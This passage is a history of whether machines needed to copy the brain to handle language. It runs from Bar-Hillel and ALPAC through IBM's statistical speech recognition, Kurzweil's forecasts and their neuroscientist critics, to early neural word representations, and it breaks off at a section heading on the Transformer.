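Language models can now tell which kind of pen is meant in Bar-Hillel's example "The box was in the pen". They learned to do this statistically, an approach he had dismissed. They trained on enormous amounts of text, which constantly implies how large boxes and playpens are, so nobody had to write the encyclopedia he thought a translation machine would need. His longer survey of the field, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), has a section criticising the "overestimation of statistics". He seems to have assumed that people would have to enter the knowledge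 by hand, and he was right that doing so is hopeless.

American agencies had meanwhile asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the machine translation research they were funding. The Academy's Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC, reported in 1966 that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and about twice as expensive, and that there was no shortage of human translators. It saw no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation, and recommended spending on linguistics and on tools to help translators. As a result, the American government largely stopped funding machine translation. ALPAC based its pessimism on the cost and quality of the translations it reviewed, which were a sound reason to doubt those systems but a poor guide to what a different method might do.

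### Pierce's letter about speech

Three years later, John Pierce, the Bell Laboratories engineer who had chaired ALPAC, published a letter called "Whither Speech Recognition?" in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. In the abstract, which IEEE (2021) reproduces in a presentation, he conceded that speech recognition had glamour and money, but said that its results had been less glamorous and that general-purpose recognition "seems far away".

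Pierce started from the psychologist William James's claim that memory supplies much of what people think they hear. His example, as summarised in *Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui, 2015), was that native English speakers on a noisy train can follow a conversation that a foreigner fluent in English cannot make out. The sound is the same for both, so the native speakers must be guessing what they cannot hear from their knowledge of the language and of what people are likely to say. Pierce concluded that general speech recognition would need a machine with a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language.

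Pierce described an ability the machine would need, but he did not say that anyone must explain or copy the brain to provide it. Even so, his condition would make speech recognition about as hard as artificial intelligence as a whole. People use everything they know when they listen, but he did not establish that a machine must do the same. It may need only a small part of that knowledge, enough to tell a likely string of words from an unlikely one.

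Furui writes that the letter led Bell Laboratories to stop its research on speech recognition, and that the work resumed only some years later, when Itakura, a researcher on loan from the Japanese telephone company NTT, took it up.

### IBM's statistical method

Many engineers in the 1960s assumed they would need help from people who studied human beings. *Machine recognition of human language*, a 1965 survey in *IEEE Spectrum*, advised electrical engineers to consider at least the work of phoneticians, linguists, psycholinguists and neurophysiologists.

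In 1961 the IBM engineer William Dersch demonstrated Shoebox, a machine with 31 transistors that recognised the ten spoken digits and six spoken commands. It classified sounds as voiced or frictional and identified words by patterns the human ear does not notice. According to IBM's *Speech recognition*, a history on the company's website, *Time* magazine reported that Dersch thought imitating human hearing was like designing an aeroplane by copying a bird's feathers.

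IBM started a larger speech recognition group in 1972. Frederick Jelinek recalls in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009) that the company was afraid computers would soon be fast enough for every purpose and customers would stop buying better ones. Speech recognition promised to need a lot of computing power. Jelinek, who took charge of the group that summer, came from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels, and he treated speech as such a message. The speaker has some words in mind, the voice and microphone turn them into sound, and the machine has to work back from the sound to the words.

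Call the recorded sound *A* and a possible string of words *W*. The machine wants the *W* that is most probable given *A*. By Bayes' theorem, that probability is P(*A*|*W*) · P(*W*) / P(*A*), and P(*A*) is the same whichever words the machine is considering. So it can ignore P(*A*) and look for the *W* that maximises

P(*A*|*W*) · P(*W*)

The factor P(*A*|*W*) is the probability that someone saying the words *W* will produce the sound *A*. The group estimated it from recordings of people reading known sentences. The factor P(*W*) is the probability that the speaker would say those words, before the machine has heard anything. The group estimated it from written text and called it the language model, a term people now use for systems like ChatGPT. Neither factor depends on a theory of the ear or the brain.

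An example with invented numbers shows how the two work together. Suppose somebody says something that could be "I scream" or "ice cream", and the sound fits "I scream" slightly better. In a training text of a million words, "I scream" occurs twice and "ice cream" 40 times, so their probabilities are 2 × 10⁻⁶ and 4 × 10⁻⁵.

| Words | Fit to the sound, P(*A* given *W*) | Probability of the words, P(*W*) | Product |
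|---|---|---|---|
| I scream | 0.003 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| ice cream | 0.002 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |

The machine writes "ice cream" because that phrase's product is about 13 times as large. A clearer recording could reverse the decision by widening the gap between the figures for the sound.

If "I scream" never occurs in the training text, simple counting makes P(*W*) zero, and the machine can never write the phrase, however distinctly someone says it. The group fixed this by combining a word's frequency after the preceding words with its overall frequency. Suppose that "scream" never follows "I" but makes up ten of the text's million words, and that the two frequencies have weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The probability of "scream" after "I" is then 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.00001, or one in a million, which is enough for the machine to write "I scream" when the recording is clear. In practice IBM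 predicted each word from the two before it. The group had hoped for something closer to English grammar, and a linguist on the team had promised to "just make a little grammar", but that grammar never appeared.

A table of three-word sequences contains very little of what a native speaker knows about the language, yet it did a useful part of the work that Pierce thought required intelligence. It could not do all of that work. Such a model predicts the last word of Bar-Hillel's sentence from "in the" alone, so its prediction is the same whether a box or some ink was in the pen.

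By 1984 the group had a system called Tangora, named after a champion typist. It transcribed sentences from IBM's internal correspondence in close to real time, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Speakers had to pause between words, and the system had to learn each person's voice separately. Its vocabulary was much larger than Shoebox's sixteen words, but it was still a long way from the general-purpose recognition that Pierce had considered.

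In 1987 the group applied the same formula to translation, with a French sentence in place of the sound. The program treated the French as a distorted version of an English sentence and looked for the English most likely to have produced it. The group took its examples from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages. None of the researchers spoke French at first, so several of them took a two-week course. Peter Brown and colleagues, including Jelinek, published the first full results in 1990. They tried the program on 73 sentences and judged 48 per cent of its translations acceptable. Correcting its output by hand took about 60 per cent fewer keystrokes than typing translations from scratch.

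The group submitted its early results to Coling, a leading conference on computational linguistics. In March 1988 an anonymous reviewer replied that the field had recognised by 1950 that the statistical approach was mistaken, and added that "the crude force of computers is not science." Jelinek printed the review in his 2009 history, by which time statistical methods dominated both speech recognition and translation.

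### Aeroplanes do have wings

Jelinek summed up his approach in a remark that became well known in the field, "Airplanes don't flap their wings." He gave a longer version to IBM's magazine *THINK* in 1987. IBM quotes him as saying that a machine that has to move uses wheels, and one that has to fly flies like an aeroplane. He said his group had wanted "to find the natural way for the machine to do it", without exhaustively studying how people listen.

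Hynek Hermansky, a speech-processing engineer, replied that aeroplanes do have wings, and made his case at length in "Should Recognizers Have Ears?" (1998). He thought the useful features of hearing were those that discard information irrelevant to the words, such as the peculiarities of one person's voice. He did not want engineers to reproduce hearing in full, and warned against adding scattered facts about the ear just because they were true.

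In 1990 Hermansky had shown how this could work, with a method he called perceptual linear prediction. A speech recogniser first reduces each short slice of sound to a few numbers that describe how the energy is spread over low and high frequencies. The usual method treated all frequencies alike, but Hermansky adjusted the description to fit the results of listening experiments.

1. The ear separates low frequencies more finely than high ones. Hermansky converted each frequency *f*, in cycles per second, to a position 6 · arsinh(*f*/600) on a scale of hearing. On that scale the step from 300 to 400 is about 0.86 of a unit, and the step from 3,000 to 3,100 only 0.19. High frequencies therefore merge into broader bands.
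2. People are more sensitive to some frequencies than to others, so he strengthened or weakened each band to match.
3. Loudness grows more slowly than physical intensity. He took the cube root of the intensity, so that a sound eight times as intense counts as twice as loud.
4. He then fitted a smooth curve with at most two peaks to the result. People's vocal tracts differ in size and shape, and much of the fine detail that the curve leaves out belongs to the speaker and not to the word.

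This kind of coarse description helped most when a recogniser had to recognise speech from people who were not in its training recordings. Tangora had avoided that problem by learning each voice separately. Hermansky's method also needed only a few numbers to describe each slice of sound.

His results are good evidence that knowledge of human hearing can improve a machine, but not that a machine needs it. He used measurements of what people can and cannot hear, and did not need to know how nerves produce those abilities. The features also fitted easily into statistical recognisers, so engineers combined the two. Whisper, a recogniser that OpenAI trained on 680,000 hours of recordings and released in 2022, still takes in sound on a frequency scale that psychologists drew up from listening experiments in the 1930s.

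### How far machines were from human listeners

In the early 1990s most researchers thought that the remaining gap between machine and human speech recognition was small. At a colloquium whose proceedings appeared in 1994, both speakers in the session on advanced recognition held that the best experimental systems made only about ten times as many errors as people, and that systems with human-like performance would strongly resemble those already in the laboratory. Stephen Levinson, who chaired the discussion, disagreed. In *Speech Recognition Technology* he argued that researchers were converting sound to text when they should be extracting meaning, and he compared them to astronomers who kept adding circles to an Earth-centred model. He predicted painfully slow improvement until a revolution in the underlying science, and then human-level recognition everywhere in 40 to 50 years (2034 to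 2044). He wanted more research on "nearly anthropomorphic" technology, but he based his date on the science of meaning, not on the brain.

Richard Lippmann (1997) replaced these impressions with measurements in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, which collected the lowest published error rates for people and for machines on the same or similar recordings.

| Material | Human error | Machine error | Machine errors for each human one |
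|---|---|---|---|
| Strings of digits | 0.009% | 0.72% | 80 |
| Letters of the alphabet | 1.6% | 5% | 3 |
| Sentences for questioning a naval database | 0.1% | 3.6% | 36 |
| Random words, with no help from context | 2% | 17% | 8.5 |
| Newspaper sentences in heavy car noise | about 1% | 12.8% | 13 |
| Telephone conversations | 4% | 43% | 11 |

The digit figures are for whole strings, and the rows for letters and random words compare people and machines on different recordings. The human figure for the naval sentences comes from one listener, who got three words wrong out of 2,561. The comparison also favors the machines, because Lippmann took the best system for each kind of material, and no single system did so well on all of them. So the optimists were right to speak of a factor of ten in some cases, but on telephone conversation, the material closest to everyday speech, the machines still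 got 43 words in a hundred wrong, which made them not much use for taking notes.

Lippmann's results also show that Pierce was wrong to put the difficulty almost entirely in knowledge of the language, since a good deal of it lay in hearing. Listeners had an error rate of only 2 per cent on nonsense sentences whose main words were chosen at random from a list, though they should have done badly if people hear mostly by guessing. In another experiment, Lippmann and a colleague used short clips from telephone calls that a machine had picked out as possibly containing a given word. When people heard almost nothing but the word itself, their judgements cut the share of missed words from the machine's 31.1 per cent to 12.8. Adding two seconds of speech on either side cut it to 7.4, close to the best possible score of 7.2. Context clearly helped, but people were already much better than machines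 at telling similar sounds apart, and Lippmann recommended more basic research on that ability.

Speech recognition improved slowly at first, much as Levinson had predicted. In the early 2000s Speech Technology's *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research* put the error rate for telephone conversations at 25 to 30 per cent. Neural networks then reduced it quickly. In October 2016 researchers at Microsoft reported an error rate of about 5.9 per cent on a standard set of telephone conversations, the same as the professional transcribers they had hired. The next year IBM measured other transcribers at 5.1 per cent, so Microsoft's claim to have matched people was a little early, but the gap had nearly closed. Levinson's date was too late for this kind of speech, and engineers reached this accuracy without first giving up transcription as the goal.

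By 2025 the best recognisers made fewer than two errors in a hundred words on clear recordings of people reading aloud. Meetings, with several speakers and distant microphones, remained harder. NVIDIA reported error rates of about 1.6 per cent on audiobooks and 10 per cent on meetings for Canary-Qwen, which it released that July. Results also depended on the language. Meta's Omnilingual ASR, released in November 2025, covers more than 1,600 languages and got fewer than one character in ten wrong in 78 per cent of them. By 2026 spoken conversation with an assistant such as ChatGPT was ordinary. Canary-Qwen contains a general-purpose language model, Qwen, which turns the processed sound into text. Pierce had reason to think that a recogniser would need to know the language well, though Qwen gained that knowledge by being trained on text.

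## 2000 to 2012: forecasts that waited for neuroscience

Engineers at one of Ray Kurzweil's companies spent years playing thousands of hours of recordings to a research computer and correcting its mistakes, until it could follow continuous speech. Kurzweil knew from this work that a machine could learn to recognise speech from examples, but he still expected the design of machines with the whole range of human abilities to come from the brain. Many other forecasters of the 2000s agreed, whether they thought such machines were twenty years away or a hundred.

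### Kurzweil's schedule

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) predicted when the hardware for such machines would exist by extrapolating computer power until it matched an estimate of the brain's, a method later forecasters reused. He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain by studying it to work out its principles of operation.

Kurzweil thought reverse-engineering the brain would go quickly. Brain scanners were doubling their resolution every year, and researchers were turning the new data into working models almost as fast as they collected it. They had already modeled about two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. One model, by the neuroscientist Lloyd Watts, copied five parallel pathways in the hearing system and could locate and identify sounds. Kurzweil expected that in the 2020s billions of nanobots (robots about the size of a blood cell)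 would travel through the brain's capillaries and record its activity from inside.

| What Kurzweil expected | When | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed understanding of how every brain region works | about 2025 | Not achieved |
| Nanobots scan a working brain from inside | 2020s | No such device exists |
| Effective software models of human intelligence | mid-2020s | Programs converse and solve problems in ordinary language, but nobody built them from models of the brain |
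| A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Date not reached, though language models already fool judges in short conversations |
| People upload their minds to computers | end of the 2030s | Date not reached |

Kurzweil's dates for machines have been much more accurate than his dates for neuroscience. The software came roughly when he said it would, but without the understanding of the brain that he thought would produce it. He deserves credit for the date, but his reasons were partly wrong. A reader in 2005 who accepted his reasoning but doubted his claims about brain scanning would have had no reason to expect talking machines by the 2020s.

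On the flight analogy, Kurzweil wrote that flying machines do not try to re-create the physiology and mechanics of birds, and that most technology had likewise not copied nature. He expected this to change as tools for studying nature improved. He thought AI researchers had mostly used methods unrelated to the brain because they had lacked instruments good enough to show them how it works. He called learning from the brain the "most compelling scenario" for getting the software, which is weaker than saying there was no other way.

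Kurzweil often met colleagues who argued that it would take a century or longer to understand the brain's methods in detail. He replied that they were assuming progress would continue at its current rate. They were arguing about how long neuroscience would take, without asking whether machines had to wait for it.

### Hawkins and Markram

Jeff Hawkins, who had designed the PalmPilot handheld computer, made the most direct case for studying the brain first in his 2004 book *On Intelligence*, written with the science journalist Sandra Blakeslee. He thought AI had stalled because its researchers were trying to reproduce intelligent behaviour without finding out what intelligence is, and that they should study the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. He relied on a 1978 proposal by the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who had noticed that the cortex looks much the same everywhere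 and suggested that every part of it does the same basic operation, whether it handles sight, touch or language.

Hawkins believed that this operation was prediction. The cortex stores sequences of patterns and uses them to predict what it will sense next, and a person notices something when the prediction fails. He criticized the neural networks of the time because most of them dealt with fixed patterns and ignored time. He also objected that they had no feedback, though the cortex has many connections from higher areas to lower ones, and that they lacked its layered, hierarchical structure.

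Hawkins was optimistic that people could work out the principle behind the cortex and build machines on it, and in 2005 he helped found Numenta to do that. Its software was used for tasks such as spotting unusual events in streams of data, but it did not lead to a machine that could hold a conversation. Prediction turned out to be a very good way to train a machine on language, but engineers already had that idea from IBM's statistical work on speech and did not need to study the cortex to get it.

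Hawkins did not accept behaviour as the test of intelligence, because a person lying still in the dark can be thinking. A program that writes good prose shows that machines can use language without the design he thought they needed, but it does not show that he was wrong about what intelligence is. He still argues that machines should work more like the cortex.

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, wanted to copy the brain in much finer detail. In 2005 he and IBM started the Blue Brain Project, which built computer models of brain tissue cell by cell. At a conference in Oxford in July 2009 he said his team could build a human brain in ten years. He told the BBC that a correctly built model should speak, and should behave very much as a person does. Together these statements amounted to a forecast, based entirely on biology, that a machine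 could speak by 2019.

In 2013 the European Union chose Markram's larger Human Brain Project for a programme worth about a billion euros over ten years. The next year hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its aims and management, and its organisers changed the leadership in 2015. That October Markram and his colleagues published their best-known result, a simulation of about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. It represented roughly a third of a cubic millimetre of a young rat's cortex and reproduced some patterns of electrical activity seen in living tissue. A human brain has about three million times as many neurons. The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 after spending some 600 million euros. It had produced detailed brain atlases and a shared computing service for researchers, but had not simulated a human brain.

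Markram overestimated progress on copying the brain by a wide margin. Nobody has come close to making a complete copy, so his missed date does not show that one would be unable to speak. In an October 2011 blog post, *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen*, a critic had warned against this kind of project. The writer called it a trap to emulate neurons to a certain level of fidelity and then vastly expand the model in the hope of reaching human intelligence, and predicted that it would waste billions of dollars. The warning has held up so far for detailed models of brain tissue, but it was badly wrong about expansion in general, since engineers got machines to use language by enlarging neural networks far cruder than anything Markram built.

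### Linden on data and understanding

Few brain researchers shared Kurzweil's confidence. IEEE Spectrum's *The Consciousness Conundrum* quotes the neuroscientist Eric Kandel, who had won a Nobel Prize for work on memory, answering a question about how a brain makes a conscious mind: "No one has the foggiest notion." But Kandel was talking about consciousness, and people might understand a good deal about how the brain produces speech without being able to explain consciousness.

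David Linden's *The Singularity is Far* (2011) gave a more detailed objection. Linden, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University who had studied memory for 28 years, accepted that data about the brain were growing exponentially but denied that understanding was growing the same way. Biologists had sequenced the whole human genome, but nobody could tell from the sequence how a fertilised egg becomes a newborn. The Allen Brain Atlas mapped where almost every gene is active in a mouse's brain, and Linden called it a wonderful tool that had produced few sudden insights. The important discoveries in genetics had come slowly, from small laboratories.

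Something that doubles every year grows about a millionfold in twenty years (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), while something that grows linearly makes only twenty times its first year's progress. Kurzweil's forecast required our understanding of the brain to grow exponentially.

Linden also doubted Kurzweil's nanobots, which were to be seven microns across, about half the width of a typical neuron's cell body. He compared one to a Volkswagen Beetle in a car park stretching to the horizon, where the other vehicles are half an inch apart with vital cables in the gaps. Each nanobot would also need its own power source and have to evade the cells that attack foreign bodies in the brain. Linden thought people would eventually solve all these problems and the mysteries of the brain, but not by the 2020s or 2030s.

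Linden has been right about nanobots so far, and nothing since has shown the exponential growth in understanding that he denied. But he was arguing against brain nanobots and mind-uploading, and did not claim that machines must wait for neuroscience before they can talk. His argument counts against an early date for talking machines only if one also assumes, as Kurzweil did, that the software will come from the brain.

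### Allen and Greaves

Paul Allen and Mark Greaves did make that assumption, or something close to it, in an October 2011 article, where they predicted that people would still be wondering in 2100 whether the singularity was near. They argued that faster computers would not be enough without smarter software. According to AI Impacts' summary, they saw three ways to get it: understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. They thought none of the three likely by 2045.

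Paul Allen and Mark Greaves doubted that neuroscientists would understand the brain in time, because progress in their field had been irregular. Researchers had found that connections between neurons can strengthen for long periods, that the cortex is organised in columns, and that adult brains can rewire themselves. These discoveries came unpredictably, and each made scientists revise what they thought was settled. Allen and Greaves thought that duplicating a brain would require much the same understanding of how it works, just as simulating a bird's flight takes more than a diagram of its anatomy.

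They argued that the brain gets harder to understand as more is learned about it, and called this general obstacle the complexity brake. In their view, studying a natural system more deeply requires more specialised knowledge and increasingly complicated extensions to existing theories. Their example, quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), was that the closer scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find among its neurons.

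Such a brake could keep understanding growing steadily while tools improve exponentially, which is the pattern Linden thought he saw. Suppose each new level of understanding takes twice as much work as the last, and better tools let researchers do twice as much work every year. They will then complete about one level a year. If each level takes four times as much work as the last, they will complete about one every two years. Nobody knows how fast the work per level rises or how many levels there are, so the argument can't be used to predict a date. To judge the claim, AI Impacts wanted comparable measures of progress in brain science and in AI.

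Allen and Greaves seriously considered the route that ignores the brain, but found that the AI programs it had produced were brittle. A program that played excellent chess could not use its skill in any other game. The best programs for medical diagnosis held an immense amount of detail about the human body, but could not work out that a tightrope walker would have a great sense of balance. This was a fair description of AI in 2011. They suggested that the programs were brittle because researchers had built systems with deep knowledge of narrow subjects and hoped to combine them, whereas children acquire general knowledge of the world first and add specialized knowledge later.

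Allen and Greaves diagnosed the problem well. Engineers later trained language models on text about nearly everything, and only afterwards on particular tasks, which is the order Allen and Greaves said people follow. But the two had not foreseen that engineers could do this without a theory of human cognition. Language models now handle the tightrope question easily.

At the time, one commenter in the forum thread *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule* agreed with an earlier reader that Allen focused too much on copying human intelligence. The commenter also suspected that once an AI could make the tightrope inference, machines with general human intelligence would probably not be far off. A system could get this one inference right while failing at much else, but the commenter treated it as a sign of general knowledge, and a system would need general knowledge to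 make such inferences on any subject.

### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil replied on 19 October 2011 in *Kurzweil responds*. He complained that Allen and Greaves had used the title of his book apparently without reading it, since they cited only a 2001 essay. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* quotes the main points from the rest of his reply.

Allen and Greaves had said that Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, the claim that information technology improves exponentially, was not a law of physics and would hold until it stopped holding. Kurzweil compared it to the laws of thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of one gas particle, but the behaviour of the whole gas is highly predictable, and he thought the same was true of many unpredictable technology projects taken together. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the averages for a gas are reliable only when it has an enormous number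 of particles that move nearly independently. Technology companies are far fewer, and they respond to the same prices and investors and to each other.

He had a better answer to the objection that such trends always end. In the 1950s engineers improved computers by shrinking vacuum tubes. As that trend approached its limit, pressure grew to find a replacement, and computers kept improving by other means after it ended.

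Allen and Greaves had written that evolution and the environment had individually refined every circuit in the brain. Kurzweil's most interesting argument was that the brain could not have a separate design for each circuit, because the design has to fit in the genome. The brain has about 10¹⁴ connections among 10¹¹ neurons, and picking out one neuron from 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits. A list of where every connection goes would therefore need about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or some 460 trillion bytes. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, and Kurzweil estimated that it comes to between 30 and 100 million once its repetitions are removed. Only a little over half of that describes the brain. The list would be roughly ten million times too long to fit, so the brain's design must consist of patterns that repeat many times, with experience filling in the rest.

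This is a sound argument about how much design there is, but a much weaker guide to how long people will need to find it, because a short description can be very hard to read. Linden's example of the egg and the newborn illustrates this, since biologists have the entire genome and still cannot read the design from it. Allen and Greaves had also mentioned the environment, which the size of the genome does not limit. Kurzweil agreed that learning adds a great deal of information, and said the same is true of AI systems. This has proved true of language models. The program that trains one is short, and nearly all of the finished model's information comes from its training.

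Kurzweil also denied that he wanted to simulate a whole brain without understanding it. He wanted biologically inspired methods that would speed up AI, and he noted that much of the field had progressed without significant insight into how the brain does similar things. That progress was the main argument against a brain-first forecast, but he did not conclude from it that such a forecast was wrong.

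Lincoln Cannon, a technologist who wrote about the singularity on his blog, rejected the premise, shared by Kurzweil and his critics, that people would first have to understand the brain. In *The Singularity Doesn't Require Understanding* (2011), Cannon granted Linden's claim that knowledge of the brain grows linearly, but replied that people might not need that knowledge if they could emulate a brain from scans. He made the same reply to Allen that October in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011). Kurzweil had considered this possibility in 2005 and thought it unlikely to work in practice, because people would need a theory of the brain to know which details to copy. Kurzweil agreed with Allen and Greaves on this point. Cannon was right that engineers can build things they do not understand, but they have done so by training networks, without using brain scans.

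Fifteen years later, two of the three routes look much as Allen and Greaves described them. Scientists do not have a detailed account of how the brain produces thought, and nobody has duplicated a human brain. Allen and Greaves were wrong about the third route, AI research, which they expected to improve slowly, partly because the complexity brake would operate there too. Engineers instead made neural networks far more capable mainly by giving them more data and computation, without needing a steadily more complicated theory. The forecast is still open, but it can no longer rest on slow progress in AI.

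### Koch's ten million years

Christof Koch, who had become chief scientific officer of the brain institute that Allen founded, gave the longest estimate of how much work neuroscience had left. In *Modular Biological Complexity*, Koch (2012) responded to claims that computers would be able to simulate a whole human brain within a decade, and that people would then understand it, cure all diseases and upload themselves. He argued that living things have huge numbers of very different parts, which affect each other over distances from nanometres to metres and over times from microseconds to years, and that understanding them completely requires probing a large fraction of those interactions.

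The chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar explained Koch's calculation in Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain*. Koch used the Bell number, which counts the ways of sorting a set of different objects into groups. Three objects can be sorted in five ways (all together, all separate, or one of three splits into a pair and a single), and ten objects in 115,975 ways. Koch treated each way of grouping the parts as an interaction that somebody might have to examine. The sending side of a single synapse contains about a thousand kinds of protein. For the visual cortex, Koch used two million components and estimated that the work would take about ten million years, even if its speed improved exponentially.

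Kurzweil's exponential growth could still leave such a long wait because the Bell number grows faster than exponentially with the size of the system. The Bell number of two million has about 9.6 million digits. If laboratories could test ten times as many interactions every year, their capacity would gain one digit a year, and they would need about 9.6 million years. If their capacity doubled every eighteen months, they would need about 48 million years. Starting with a billion times more equipment would save nine years in the faster case.

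Koch did not conclude that the brain is beyond understanding. Engineers can understand a circuit with many parts because they group the parts into modules that interact with each other in only a few ways, which lets them study the inside of each module separately. Ten parts can be grouped in 115,975 ways. If they form two modules of five, the parts within each module can be grouped in only 52 ways, and the two modules can be together or apart, which makes 52 + 52 + 2 = 106 cases in all.

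The time neuroscience needs depends on how modular the brain is. Jogalekar thought it probably was modular, but said that nobody knew how to define the modules or how many there were. He also thought that adding one more protein to a pair of neurons might change their behaviour in a way no one could predict from the parts, and that the modules might change from moment to moment because the brain does.

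Koch was writing about what it would take to understand the brain completely, and his reasoning gives no minimum time for building an intelligent machine. An artificial neural network with two million units has the same Bell number as the visual cortex in his example, yet engineers train networks of that size and much larger ones by backpropagation, without listing the interactions. Combining Koch's figure with the premise that machines must wait for a complete understanding of the brain would put talking machines about ten million years away, though Koch did not make this forecast himself.

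### The Nature forum

In February 2012, *Nature* marked the centenary of Alan Turing's birth by asking four people whether the brain is a good model for machine intelligence. The forum, *Turing centenary* (2012), shows how divided informed opinion was just before neural networks began to improve rapidly.

Dennis Bray, a physiologist at Cambridge, said that whether to model machines on the brain depends on the aim. He thought people who want more intelligent and dexterous machines should use silicon, and people who want to reproduce the human brain should look for other materials. He considered it naive to represent a synapse, with its hundreds of different proteins, by a single line of code. But he also pointed to Watson, the IBM computer that beat two human champions on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson coped with colloquial English, puns and jokes, though its workings were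 not based on the brain. Most software engineers, Bray wrote, neither know nor care about anatomy. Of the four, he came closest to the flight analogy, and he could cite a machine that handled language as evidence for it.

Amnon Shashua, a computer scientist who had co-founded the driver-assistance company Mobileye, also stressed the differences. Signals in the brain travel five or six orders of magnitude more slowly than in a modern processor, and the brain compensates with many layers working in parallel. A computer can use brute force because it is fast and has practically unlimited memory. Volvo's pedestrian detector, which Mobileye developed, had learned from millions of pictures, while a person needs far fewer. Shashua still thought that AI would advance much faster if people knew in detail how the brain performs its tasks, but he expected different methods to suit the different hardware.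 His description of machines that use data and speed to make up for learning less efficiently fits today's language models quite well.

In *Avoid the cerebral blind alley*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks objected both to treating the brain as a computer and to modelling computers on the brain. Turing had based his abstract computer of 1936 on a person calculating with pencil and paper. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described networks of neurons as circuits of logic gates, and scientists then came to treat the brain as a computer. Engineers were now proposing to model computers on that picture of the brain. Brooks thought this circular borrowing kept people from finding new models of either. He offered no replacement and gave no date for one.

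Demis Hassabis, then a neuroscientist at University College London who had recently co-founded the AI company DeepMind, complained that AI researchers had mostly ignored the brain as a source of ideas for algorithms. He thought neuroscience could suggest new designs, for example from the grid cells that animals use to find their way or the layered cells of the visual system. It could also give researchers more confidence in an existing method if the brain turned out to use something like it. He wanted people to understand the representations and processes that the brain uses, but did not ask them to copy its cells.

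Hassabis extended his argument to language, writing that if scientists knew how the brain forms concepts from what it perceives, they could connect the symbols in an artificial language system to the world of the senses. Engineers instead trained language models on text alone, without that knowledge of the brain. The models learned many useful associations and used words well, and engineers added images and sound only later.

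He claimed that neuroscience would help, which is milder than claiming that machines could not do without it. Hassabis and colleagues (2017) argued in *Neuroscience Inspired Artificial Intelligence* that the space of possible designs for a general intelligence is vast and probably contains very few that work, so researchers should study the one example known to exist. This is reasonable if good designs are rare, but the brain is less valuable as a guide if many designs work once they have enough data and computation.

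### What researchers expected to matter

Müller and Bostrom let respondents to their 2012 and 2013 survey choose as many research approaches as they liked, and the full results give a wider sample of opinion.

| Research approach | Respondents who chose it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 48% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42% |
| Algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience | 42% |
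| Artificial neural networks | 40% |
| Faster computing hardware | 37% |
| Large-scale datasets | 36% |
| Embodied systems | 35% |
| Methods that nobody yet knows | 33% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29% |
| Logic-based systems | 21% |

Integrated cognitive architectures are programs that combine memory, reasoning and perception in a single design, often based on a theory of the human mind. Embodied systems are machines that learn by acting through a body. The three most popular choices therefore all drew on the study of minds or brains, but none had a majority, and someone can be interested in cognitive science without believing that machines must wait for it.

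Support for copying the brain outright varied among the groups Müller and Bostrom surveyed. Among respondents who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, 46 per cent chose whole brain emulation, compared with none of the respondents from the hundred most cited authors in AI.

Engineers later built language models by combining neural networks, faster hardware and very large datasets, which ranked fourth, fifth and sixth in the survey. More than a third of respondents chose each one, but the published percentages do not show how many chose all three, and respondents were not asked whether those three might be enough without neuroscience.

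## 2012 to 2022: how machines came to use language

In the autumn of 2012, the results of ImageNet, an annual contest in naming the objects in photographs, showed how well neural networks could work with faster hardware and large datasets. Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network they had trained on 1.2 million labelled pictures, using two graphics chips of the kind that gamers buy. Its five best guesses did not include the right name on about 15 per cent of the test pictures, compared with 26 per cent for the next best entry.

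When Andrej Karpathy started a doctorate in computer vision in 2011, most researchers thought neural networks would for a long time be limited to small jobs such as reading postcodes, he recalls in a lecture, *Deep Learning for Computer Vision*. Neural networks had been held back by inadequate computers. *Helping robots see the big picture* quotes the computer scientist Yann LeCun saying that in the 1980s "we just did not have the computers that we needed". Even a supercomputer was too slow and had too little memory to learn from millions of pictures.

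Language took longer. The engineers who eventually succeeded relied on an idea that Hinton had tested on a toy problem almost thirty years earlier.

### Words as lists of numbers

IBM's statistical method counted how often words follow one another. A program that only counts treats "cat" as no more like "dog" than like "Tuesday". Hinton wanted a network to learn which words are alike without being told. In the mid-1980s he invented two families of twelve people, one English and one Italian, and wrote 104 three-word facts about them, such as "Colin has-mother Victoria". The network received the first two words and had to supply the third.

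The network's input initially consisted only of a separate unit for each person and each relationship. Hinton fed each person's input through a layer of only six units, so that each person was represented by six numbers. He trained the network by backpropagation on 100 of the facts. Some of the six units came to represent a person's generation, and others the branch of the family or the nationality, although the input didn't include any of these categories. If Colin's six numbers place him in the youngest generation of one branch, and "has-mother" means one generation up, the answer has to be a woman in the middle generation of that branch. The network could therefore complete most of the four facts that Hinton had held back.

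Hinton has called this a tiny language model. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues in Montreal applied the idea to ordinary text in 2003, with a vocabulary of about 17,000 words. In their example, a program that has seen "The cat is walking in the bedroom" should find "A dog was running in a room" plausible, because the two sentences use words with similar lists of numbers. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google found that subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gave a result close to the numbers for "queen".

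### From translation to the Transformer

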